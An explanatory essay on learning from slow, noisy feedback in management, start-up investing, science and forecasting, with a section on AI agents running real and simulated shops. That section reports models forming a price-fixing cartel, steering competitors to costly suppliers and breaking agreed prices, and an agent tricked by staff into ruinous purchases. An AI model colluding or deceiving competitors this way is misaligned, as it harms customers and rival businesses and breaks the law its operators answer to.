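The benefits lasted longer than the three years that a leading consulting firm expected. When Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017, the treated plants had lost about 40% of their original improvement in practices, but they were still well ahead of the control plants, and their output per worker was 35% higher. The output figure is less reliable than the earlier ones because the researchers had only two months of consultants' time and had to estimate it from basic data. Plants were more likely to drop practices when the plant manager changed or the directors were busy. So a company can lose even a practice that has proved profitable if the people who maintained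 it leave.

### Strategy without a control group

The Indian mill owners could see within weeks whether fewer bolts of cloth had oil stains. It would have taken them much longer to learn whether they should have been making cloth at all, and the answer would have depended on fashion, exchange rates and what other mills did.

Strategic decisions are also rare. Suppose an average manager's big decisions turn out well half the time, and a better manager's more often. Suppose also that every decision has a clear result and that the results don't affect one another. The table shows roughly how many decisions it takes to have an 80% chance of recognising the better manager, with a 5% chance of mistaking an average one for better.

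| Better manager's success rate | Decisions needed | At one a week | At two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 | 3 years | 76 years |
| 70% | about 37 | 8 months | 18 years |
| 80% | about 15 | 3 to 4 months | 7 to 8 years |

These delays don't include the years each result takes to arrive. People may never agree on whether a merger succeeded, because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

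A company can sometimes get evidence sooner by testing a decision on a small scale. A chain with a hundred shops can try a new price in 50 of them and compare the results with the other 50. It can also open one shop in a new city before opening ten. That pilot is a proxy, though, and may mislead if competitors ignore one new shop but respond aggressively to ten. Some choices, such as whether to merge with a rival, can't be tested on a small scale.

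### AI systems that run shops

AI systems have started to run small businesses, first in simulation and then in real offices and shops. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded the agent-testing company Andon Labs, created a simulated vending-machine business for AI agents to run. Their *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that the agents could handle each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but often got worse over long runs.

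Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a real shop, a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money over about a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and gave almost anyone a discount. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It received clear feedback almost immediately but did not reliably use it. Anthropic had not trained the model for the job, and the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once, so it relied on notes.

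Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that newer models with better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks in San Francisco, New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making the shopkeeper agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same weaknesses.

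People who tried to trick the agents still succeeded. Staff at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar kiosk that began with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, its agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and the kiosk ended in financial ruin.

Results in simulation have improved quickly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and is scored on its final balance. The new version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Starting from $500, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, each averaged over five runs.

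In another version, models run competing vending machines in the same place. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and directed competitors to expensive suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A score based only on money can therefore reward conduct that would get a real company prosecuted.

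Models do less well in harder simulations. In one released in 2026, which lasts 500 simulated days, only three models finished with more than their starting $1 million, and a fixed set of rules did better than every model tested.

Real shops are even harder to judge. Andon Labs opened one in San Francisco in 2026 and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Rent alone costs $90,000 a year. Within two weeks, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. The agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money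 fast.

The company's café in Stockholm received much better press. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared about two weeks after the café opened. But an AI-run café attracts curious visitors at first, so two weeks of sales are weak evidence of how many regular customers it will have.

### What a simulated year can show

The feedback loop in a simulated year can be shorter than a year. The vending business sells things throughout the year, so a model can find out that a price is too high long before December. The test mainly measures whether a model can keep track of stock, suppliers and earlier decisions while it handles many short tasks.

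It also takes much less than a year of subjective time, because most of the simulated year passes without requiring the model to do anything. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that a run takes many millions of tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. If a run took 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, it would amount to about 25 days of experience at Cotra's reading speed.

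In a simulation, a developer can rerun the same year with one decision changed, which gives a manager something close to a control group. Sterman's benchmark for the beer game came from a simple search of this kind. A model could also practise running a simulated company far more times than any executive could run a real one.

But Sterman's computer simulated the game itself, so whatever worked in the simulation would work in the game. Nobody has an equally accurate simulation of a real market. Andon Labs added unreliable suppliers to its simulation after experience with real machines. It had installed seven by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but it can't get such experience with a product that nobody has sold yet or a competitor that doesn't exist. A model trained heavily in such a simulation might learn the simulation designers' assumptions about customers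 instead of how customers behave.

The vending test leaves out other parts of strategy too. The model doesn't choose what kind of business to run. And because only the final balance counts, it gains nothing from an investment that pays off in the second year, or from keeping its suppliers' trust beyond the last day. A vending test could avoid this second problem the way Sterman avoided a similar one in the beer game, by telling players that it would last 50 weeks and stopping it after about 36.

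Five runs are also too few to separate similar models. Claude Opus 5 finished only $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, while the leaderboard's margins of error for the two were about $2,100 and $1,200. *AutoVend* (2026) adds that a final outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded. Some newer tests, covering supermarkets and online shops as well as vending machines, are therefore designed to trace gains and losses to particular actions. This is much easier in a simulation, where researchers have a complete record, than in a real company.

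### Many short decisions or a few long ones

The Indian trial is the best evidence for the view that management consists mostly of short decisions with usable feedback. Ordinary changes to maintenance, stock control and quality checks roughly doubled profits without a new product or market. Project Vend also supports this view, though on a tiny scale, because a rule about checking costs helped more than an AI chief executive did. If this view is right, an AI could learn most of a manager's job from quick results, and company records could provide many more examples than one person sees in a career.

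The opposite view is that good operations matter less than a few decisions about what to make, where to sell it and whom to put in charge. A well-run factory can still go bankrupt if people stop buying its product. The Indian trial can't rule this out, because it never varied the firms' strategies. Most of the shop experiments can't either, because the participants had already chosen their business. Start-ups are a better place to look for evidence, because one early choice may decide the outcome years later.

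The two kinds of decision also overlap. The Indian firms could have used their records to see where they were losing money, but somebody senior first had to decide to do that, and for years nobody did. Bloom and colleagues mainly blame a lack of information about better practices. The consultants supplied that information from other companies' experience, so the owners didn't have to discover it through decades of trial and error. An AI trained on business writing would probably know most of the 38 practices already.

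Other companies' experience is less useful for strategy. An AI could study thousands of past mergers and new products without waiting for results, but executives don't choose strategies at random. A company may buy a rival because it is already doing well or because it is desperate, and the records rarely show what would have happened without the purchase. Whether experienced executives can judge such cases by intuition depends partly on how regular the patterns are.

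So the first view is probably right about most of the hours managers work, but the evidence doesn't settle where most of the value lies. Bloom and colleagues could measure the value of daily quality meetings because they could assign the meetings to some plants and not others. To test strategy in a comparable way, researchers would have to persuade dozens of companies to let them choose the companies' markets at random, then wait years for the results.

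## Founding and funding start-ups

Venture capitalists buy shares in many young companies, so they get more chances to learn than an executive who makes two big decisions a year. Cotra suggested that much of their work consists of roughly independent episodes, in which the investor studies a company, decides whether and how much to invest, then moves on to the next one. She thought a model that did this better than people could be valuable even if it couldn't maintain the long professional relationships the job also involves.

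Deciding to found or fund a start-up takes little time compared with finding out whether the decision was right. According to *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), start-ups typically need 8 to 12 years to reach a stock-market listing, a sale or a very large funding round. But an investor can wait for results from many companies at once. Luck is harder to deal with than the delay, because sensible investments often fail and sometimes a foolish one makes a lot of money.

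### How many ventures it takes to recognise skill

Suppose that 20% of one investor's companies succeed and 25% of another's. The lower figure is realistic, since *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) reports that 20% of the investments in its American sample led to an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells its shares on a stock exchange.

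To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists, we need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

ventures from each investor, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. With 0.20 and 0.25, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

| Success rates | Ventures needed from each investor |
|---|---|
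| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% and 22% | about 6,500 |

An investor who already knows that the industry average is 20% can use her own results alone, but she still needs about 530 of them. Nanda and colleagues found that the average fund invests in about 18 companies, and half of all funds invest in 12 or fewer.

A partner who made two investments a year for 30 years would make 60. A partner with a 25% success rate would average 15 successes, and one with a 20% rate would average 12. But chance typically moves each total by about three, so the weaker partner would match or beat the stronger one about three times in ten.

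Founders get far fewer attempts, and they have to work on each one until it succeeds or fails. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) found in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* that founders who started a second venture-backed company did so an average of 5.3 years after the first. At that rate, a founder could start seven or eight companies in a 40-year career.

Noise can give even a short task a long effective horizon. If assessing a company took 40 hours, the 2,180 assessments in the 20% and 25% example would take about ten subjective years. Training needs the outcomes of a great many companies, though it doesn't need this much confidence in each small correction.

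The formula also assumes the outcomes are independent. Gompers and colleagues report that 52% of the computer start-ups founded in 1983 eventually went public, but only 18% of those founded in 1985. Someone who bought shares in 20 computer companies in 1983 would have learned mostly about the computer market rather than their own judgement. Even a correlation of 0.05 among the outcomes in each group of 20 almost doubles the number of ventures needed. Comparing investors who bought similar companies in the same year avoids this problem but ignores any skill they have at choosing the market.

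### Founders who succeed again

Researchers can pool thousands of careers to look for skill that one career can't reveal. Gompers and colleagues studied 8,753 founders of venture-backed companies and counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for each company's year, industry, location and stage, and for its investors' experience, they found that founders whose previous company had succeeded had a 30.3% chance of success, compared with 21.8% for those whose previous company had failed and 20.9% for first-time founders.

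Experience alone therefore seems to have helped very little. The advantage of a previous success is less certain than these figures suggest, since only 708 founders in the sample started more than one company, and about 260 of them succeeded the first time. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 14 percentage points.

The most obvious explanation is that some founders are more skilled. But a success may also attract better engineers, customers and suppliers to the founder's next company, even if the founder was merely lucky. To test for this effect, Gompers and colleagues split each founder's first result into two parts: the success rate of other companies founded in the same industry and year, which they used to measure market timing, and how much better or worse the founder did than those companies.

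Good timing and beating competitors both predicted a founder's later success. Founders with good timing also tended to beat their competitors in the next venture, but founders who had beaten their competitors did not go on to choose better markets. If good timing and good management were the same talent, we would expect each to predict the other. Gompers and colleagues concluded that a record of good timing helps a founder attract better people and customers.

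Timing may be less of a skill than Gompers and colleagues suggest. About 60% of second ventures were in the same industry as the first, so a founder could look good at timing by staying in a field that kept doing well. When the researchers adjusted for both industry and year, they could no longer detect any persistence in timing. They attribute this to well-timed ventures being concentrated in internet and biotechnology, but that explanation leaves little evidence that these founders could spot the next promising field.

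They found less support for two other explanations. Successful founders raised outside money earlier than first-time founders did, which suggests that they were not relying on their own wealth to keep the next company alive. The advantage of a previous success was also no greater when the same investor backed both companies, as it should have been if the advantage came from investors knowing more about these founders.

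### Early luck and access to deals

Success also tends to repeat among venture capital firms. Earlier research found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between the returns of a firm's consecutive funds, whereas managers who buy publicly traded shares show almost no such persistence. The usual explanation is that some venture capitalists are better at choosing companies or helping them afterwards.

Nanda, Samila and Sorenson tested this explanation on investments made between 1961 and 2008, a sample of 46,013 according to IESE Business School (2019). In their summary of the published article, Nanda and colleagues (2020) report that each extra IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on all its later ones. About half of this difference disappeared when they compared only investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of development.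 In the working paper, the advantage had largely faded by the 60th company a firm invested in.

Luck could easily produce the early differences. If each investment has a 20% chance of leading to an IPO, an investor would expect two IPOs from the first ten investments, but has about a one in eight chance of getting at least four.

To separate luck from skill, Nanda and colleagues replaced each firm's early results with those of other firms that had invested in the same markets at the same time. These substitute results predicted the firm's later success just as well as its own results did. They should have predicted it less well if success persisted because of a firm's talent for choosing or advising companies, since that talent can't affect companies the firm never invested in. Successful firms were also no better than others at choosing industries and regions where they hadn't invested before.

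Early success led firms to join larger groups of investors, see more deals and buy into companies at later stages, when it was easier to tell which were doing well. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining persistence. Nanda and colleagues concluded that successful firms mainly benefit from better access to deals. A promising company can often choose its investors, and founders accept a lower price from a prestigious firm.

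Venture capitalists may still differ in skill. Nanda and colleagues counted IPOs, not profits, and included only a firm's first investment in each company. Some firms may be better at refusing more money to failing companies, which this measure would miss. Nanda and colleagues also cite research that found large and lasting differences between individual partners.

A famous firm's results are hard to learn from because they partly reflect which companies wanted its money. A model that learned to imitate the firm might not choose well for an unknown one. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributes about 10% of success to choosing companies and 90% to finding deals and persuading founders to accept the investment. If he is roughly right, the short episodes Cotra described account for a small part of what makes an investor successful.

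### Testing an idea before building the company

Founders can learn something much sooner by testing the assumptions behind a business. For example, if the plan depends on restaurants paying for a booking service, a founder can ask 50 restaurants for a deposit before hiring anyone. Arnaldo Camuffo, a management researcher at Bocconi University, and colleagues have run randomised trials of whether teaching founders to do this helps.

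*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 116 Italian start-ups each received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers taught one group to predict how their ideas would perform and to test those predictions rigorously, as scientists do. They left the other group to use its own methods, and collected data from the companies 16 times over about a year.

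A later study, subtitled *Large Scale Replication and Extension*, covers 759 firms in four randomised trials. Founders who learned the scientific method were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, whereas other founders more often made none or many. The researchers think this is because the method helps founders search for good ideas more efficiently and makes them more willing to doubt the one they have.

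Abandoning an idea can be a good result if it saves years of work. On average, 5.3 years separate a founder's first two companies. A founder who gave up on each weak idea after six months could examine about ten in that time. But some abandoned ideas might have succeeded, and nobody will know which, so a training programme that rewarded founders for giving up would teach them to give up on everything.

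The evidence on how often founders change direction is also less settled than that on giving up. In an earlier draft, the researchers reported that trained founders changed direction less often and that this was associated with better performance. The published study describes a more complicated pattern. SDA Bocconi's *The science of navigating business uncertainty* adds that the effects depend on how far founders adopt the method. This is plausible, but founders who adopt it enthusiastically may differ from the others in ways that random assignment can't correct.

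Even 759 firms are too few to detect a small improvement in the rate of final success. If half received the scientific training, the combined trials would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 20% to about 29%, but would probably not detect a rise to 25%. Founders' decisions during the first year or so are easier to study, but they are a proxy for success.

### An AI adviser in Kenya

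Owners of small shops and services get faster feedback than the founders of most venture-backed companies because they can see their sales every day. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month experiment on whether AI advice could help 640 Kenyan business owners. A randomly chosen group got access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4.

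The assistant had no statistically detectable effect on average revenue or profit. According to the published version, it seems to have had opposite effects on two groups of owners. Those whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but chose different suggestions to act on.

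The assistant could produce plausible advice, but the owners had to judge which suggestions suited their businesses. A developer who trained such an assistant on users' ratings might miss the harm to struggling businesses, because their owners presumably thought the advice was good when they followed it. Training on revenue would avoid this problem, but revenue is a slower and noisier signal. GPT-4 is several generations old by 2026, so a current model might affect these businesses differently.

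### Learning from finished ventures

Developers can ask a model about old companies instead of waiting for new ones to succeed or fail. Chen and colleagues collected 9,000 anonymised profiles of founders, mostly of American companies founded between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists only the company's industry and the founder's education, jobs and earlier companies. The model predicts whether the company will succeed, and a program can check the answer immediately.

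A company counts as a success if it was sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than that amount. It counts as a failure if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start, and then was not sold, did not go public and raised no substantial further funding within eight years. A company sold for $100 million therefore belongs to neither group, and leaving out such cases probably makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

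A model could also score well by recognising the founder instead of predicting anything. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked models to name 300 of the successful founders. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77% of them from detailed profiles but only 15% from the final anonymised ones. Without web search, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17% and 1%. Anonymising the profiles removes most of the direct leakage, but a model trained in the 2020s may still know which industries did well in the 2010s, which no investor knew at the time.

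In the data, 9% of all founders had succeeded, compared with 29% of those GPT-4o chose. Chen and colleagues put the success rate at 1.9% in the real world and 5.6% for leading venture capital firms. If GPT-4o had the same error rates in a population where 1.9% succeed, about 7% of its choices would succeed. That is slightly above the leading firms' rate, but the firms chose without hindsight and could invest only where founders accepted their money.

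DeepSeek-V3's choices had the highest success rate, at 59%. But it found only 3% of the successful founders, which implies it chose about 41 of the 9,000 founders in the dataset. With so few choices, the margin of error on the success rate is around ±15 percentage points, so even a large dataset can provide little evidence about a very selective investor.

Other researchers have responded to leakage by using older models. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) gives its main results for GPT-3.5-turbo, because the training data of newer models may overlap with the test. This makes the test fairer but reveals less about what current models can do.

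*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared language models with people at ranking 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the models ranked them while fundraising was still under way, so the models could not have seen the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of pairs correctly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. The correlations for experienced managers and three investors with MBAs ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

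This is good evidence that the model made real predictions, but it predicted how much money Kickstarter projects attracted, not whether the companies later delivered the product or made a profit. The model's 870 comparisons covered only 30 projects, so luck with a few projects could change its score considerably. A rough 95% range for the 0.74 correlation is 0.5 to 0.9.

Earlier machine-learning studies mostly used proxies that arrive within a few years. *DIALECTIC* (2026) lists several, including survival for five years and a further funding round within one year. The next funding round is convenient because it comes soon and happens often, but it mainly measures what other investors think. If they prefer companies with famous backers, a model trained on it will learn to rate those companies higher too.

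### What the records leave out

Past ventures provide enough finished episodes to detect differences that no single investor could. Telling a 20% success rate from a 25% one requires 2,180 ventures, and the 9,000 profiles are about four times that number. This might be enough to improve a model that has learned most of what it needs from other training, provided it doesn't overfit to these companies.

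But the records are a biased sample of what investors see. Failed companies leave less data, and Nanda and colleagues note that their database lists many of them as still operating. Gompers and colleagues suspected that they had more information about successful firms. Most records also begin after someone has agreed to invest, so they contain few of the companies that every investor rejected. A model trained only on funded companies can learn little about what makes a proposal hopeless, and nothing about which rejections were mistakes.

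Even the most recent records are also old by the time the results are clear. With an eight-year window, a model trained in 2026 can learn only from companies founded by 2018, before there was a market for products built on large language models. Much can change in just two years, as the difference between 1983 and 1985 in the computer industry shows. Using more recent companies would require either a proxy for success that can be measured sooner or counting companies as failures before they have had time to succeed.

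Investors also use information that no public profile includes, such as how a founder answers difficult questions or what former colleagues say in private. This information may be very useful. Gompers and colleagues found that companies were about nine percentage points more likely to succeed when at least one of their investors had also backed the founder's previous venture, though this result was barely statistically significant. Venture capital firms could record their meetings and their reasons for each decision, including rejections, and later train a model on these records. A firm that started now would have to wait until the mid-2030s for most of the results.

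## How human experts learn from few complete attempts

A scientist who finishes one project a year will complete about 40 in a career, and it may take a decade to find out which of them mattered. Scientists get fewer attempts than venture capitalists, yet people still ask experienced scientists which projects are worth starting. If scientists do learn to choose well from a few dozen attempts, an AI might not need millions of long episodes either.

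### Skill or luck

It is hard to show that a particular scientist chooses well. If the average success rate in a field is 50%, the calculation used earlier for managers implies that 40 projects are just enough to recognise someone whose choices succeed 70% of the time, but far too few to recognise someone whose choices succeed 60% of the time.

Selection can also make luck look like skill. Suppose 1,000 scientists each finish 20 projects, and every project has a 20% chance of becoming important. The average scientist will have four successes, but about ten scientists will have nine or more by luck alone. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 are more skilled and succeed 30% of the time. About 20 people will then have nine or more successes, and only about 11 will be from the skilled group. A student who picked one of these 20 to imitate would have almost an even chance of picking someone who was just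 lucky.

People who succeed by luck may not realize it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, warn that such people tend to become overconfident, and say that finance is full of examples. *Learning From History* similarly criticizes business courses that rely heavily on talks by successful entrepreneurs, because they trace a success backwards and make it look inevitable.

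We could check whether the stars' next 20 projects also do well. In the example, the lucky scientists would fall back to an average of four successes. In real life, a lucky scientist might keep succeeding, because early success brings money and good students. Early success similarly brings venture capital firms better deals.

### Getting more feedback than the projects provide

A long project contains many short tasks. If a scientist makes 500 smaller decisions in each project and sees the results within days, 40 projects provide 20,000 pieces of feedback. Chess players learn this way too. A game has only one final result, but a player who loses a piece can see much sooner that something went wrong. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about 10,000 hours of practice, which comes to five to ten patterns an hour.

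In reinforcement learning, a value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from the present position. A sudden fall in the estimate gives the learner feedback long before the task ends. A scientist's feeling that a project is going nowhere could work similarly, and could save years if it is accurate. But quick results mostly show whether an experiment worked, not whether the question was worth asking. A scientist could therefore become very good at running projects without becoming much better at choosing them.

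People can also practise in their heads. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders of firefighting crews usually considered only one option before acting, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders recognised the type of fire, thought of a plan and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, or tried another if that didn't fix it. Kahneman and Klein think the commanders' experience included many imagined fires as well as real ones.

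Imagined practice is only as good as the person's understanding of how things work. Players in the beer game wrongly believed that customer demand had risen and then collapsed. Imagining another hundred weeks of the game would not have corrected this belief, because they would have imagined customers who behaved the same way.

Organisations have a similar problem with rare events. An airline can't wait for many collisions to learn from, but it can study near misses. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, found that organisations learning from so little history have to balance agreeing on what an event meant against interpreting it correctly, and that the methods they use guarantee neither valid knowledge nor better performance.

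Events that almost happened can also have consequences. *Near-histories and strategy emergence* examines two episodes in which Nokia expected to make a strategic move and didn't. The expectation alone changed people's plans and contacts, and eventually contributed to a new strategy. So when a merger falls through, an executive can't assume the company is the same as it would have been if no one had expected a merger.

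In Klein's "premortem", a team describes its plan, imagines that the plan has failed disastrously, and spends two minutes writing down the reasons. People think of more criticisms when they take the failure as certain. This helps counter overconfidence, though a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Learning from other people

Apprentices don't have to discover everything for themselves. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and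 used the results to create a training programme for new staff.

A new nurse could therefore learn from babies that other nurses had treated. But this worked because blood tests later showed which babies were infected. A senior scientist's advice about which problems are important may never be tested this way, so an apprentice might learn the scientist's mistakes along with their skill.

Imitating an expert can sometimes produce better judgements than the expert's own. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein cite, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. The tests came from 861 patients whose diagnoses were already known. He fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements and compared the model with the clinician on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they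 imitated, because a formula is consistent, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on different days.

An AI trained to imitate scientists' choices might improve on them in the same way, without seeing how any project turned out. It would average out the scientists' inconsistency but keep any bias they shared, such as a tendency to overrate fashionable topics.

People can also learn from written cases, and may not need many. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* proposes that people deal with an unfamiliar task by remembering a few especially useful examples and quickly learning from them. In computer simulations, neural networks learned effectively from small, carefully chosen sets of examples, and the most useful examples tended to be typical ones, near the centre of a group. People in behavioural experiments could also learn from small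 sets. This may help explain how a scientist who has read about hundreds of projects can judge a new kind of project after seeing two or three. But the hypothesis is about learning to sort things into categories, and categorising a project is much easier than predicting whether it will succeed.

### When experience leads to good judgement

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people can develop trustworthy intuitions only under two conditions:

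1. The situation contains reliable clues to what will happen.
2. People have enough opportunity to learn these clues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give almost the same requirements. The outcome can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they play well, but good decisions reliably improve their chances, and they play enough hands to notice. By contrast, public information is unlikely to help a trader predict a share price, because the price would already reflect it.

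Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could tell which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on which professions develop real expertise. He found it in chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges, astronomers, physicists and mathematicians, among others. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

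Physicists are on the first list, but they may not be good at choosing what to work on. Kahneman and Klein think most experts are more skilled at some parts of their work than others. A physicist can check the solution to an equation, but one choosing a research topic is in much the same position as an admissions officer, who selects a few candidates, waits years for the results and never finds out how the rejected ones would have done.

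Success at short tasks may even make people too confident about long ones. Kahneman and Klein point out that finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Clear statistics don't always correct this overconfidence. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure he understood each new candidate.

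Simple formulas often do at least as well as experts when the clues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas were still often wrong. They did better because statistics can pick up weak patterns that people miss, and a formula uses them consistently.

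So an AI might learn more than any scientist has from the same history of projects. But Kahneman and Klein say a good formula needs many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and fairly stable conditions. Research projects meet none of these requirements very well.

### How much difference practice makes

If people learn mainly through practice, those who practise more should usually perform better. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, tested this by combining 157 results from earlier studies of more than 11,000 people in total. They counted only deliberate practice (structured activities designed to improve performance). According to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014), it explained only about 12% of the differences in performance overall.

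The middle column of the table comes from a later summary in Macnamara et al. (2016), *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*. The last column restates each share as the chance that the more practised of two randomly chosen people performs better. For bell-shaped data, this chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the square root of the share.

| Field | Share of differences explained by practice | Chance that the one who practised more is better |
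|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 67% |
| Music | 21% | 65% |
| Sports | 18% | 64% |
| Education | 4% | 56% |
| Professions | under 1% | under 53% |

In the professions, knowing who has practised more barely helps predict who will perform better. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since a manager may never find out whether a strategy was right, whereas chess players always find out who won. But performance is also harder to measure in a profession than in chess. Poor measurement would weaken the measured link between practice and performance even if practice worked well, and Macnamara and her colleagues suspect that it accounts for some of the differences in performance that practice doesn't explain.

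The figures also don't show how much a beginner gains from practice. If everyone in a study had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice could explain none of the differences between them, even if nobody could have become competent without it. The figures do show that people vary a great deal in how much they gain from an hour of practice. Some chess players have become masters after little more than 3,000 hours of deliberate practice, while others have put in over 23,000.

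### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Political forecasting seems to meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who compared experts' predictions with what happened. On their reading, experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, because the task is "simply impossible".

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) give a less pessimistic account in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Tetlock's original project mostly covered forecasts of up to five years. It found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, but it had no data on whether anyone could forecast accurately over longer periods. Tetlock had also collected a few longer forecasts, which he and his colleagues were able to check in 2022.

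Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each group considered 21 countries. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes and secessions, nine of which happened within 25 years.

The researchers mainly used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The last column uses how often the events happened to estimate what a forecaster would have scored by always predicting no change.

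| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.15 |

Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and his colleagues also calculated how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. Nuclear specialists did this 98% of the time when forecasting 5 years ahead and 97% at 25 years. For the other forecasters, the figure fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, it fell from 86% to 75% for both groups.

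In the commentary, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that the spread of nuclear weapons depends on a few fairly well-defined conditions, whereas borders change for too many reasons. Etel Solingen, also a political scientist, suspects that the other forecasters relied too much on the idea that any threatened country will want a bomb. Specialists also considered domestic politics and sanctions. They gave Japan and South Korea a 5% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and Pakistan a 71% chance, while the other forecasters gave 10% and 51%.

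The specialists can't have learned this by making many 25-year forecasts and waiting for the results. In 1988, nuclear weapons had existed for only 43 years. They must have relied on other countries' histories, an understanding of causes, or feedback on shorter forecasts. Forecasters can also extend a short-term estimate with arithmetic. If the probability of an event is *f* in each period, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

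1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

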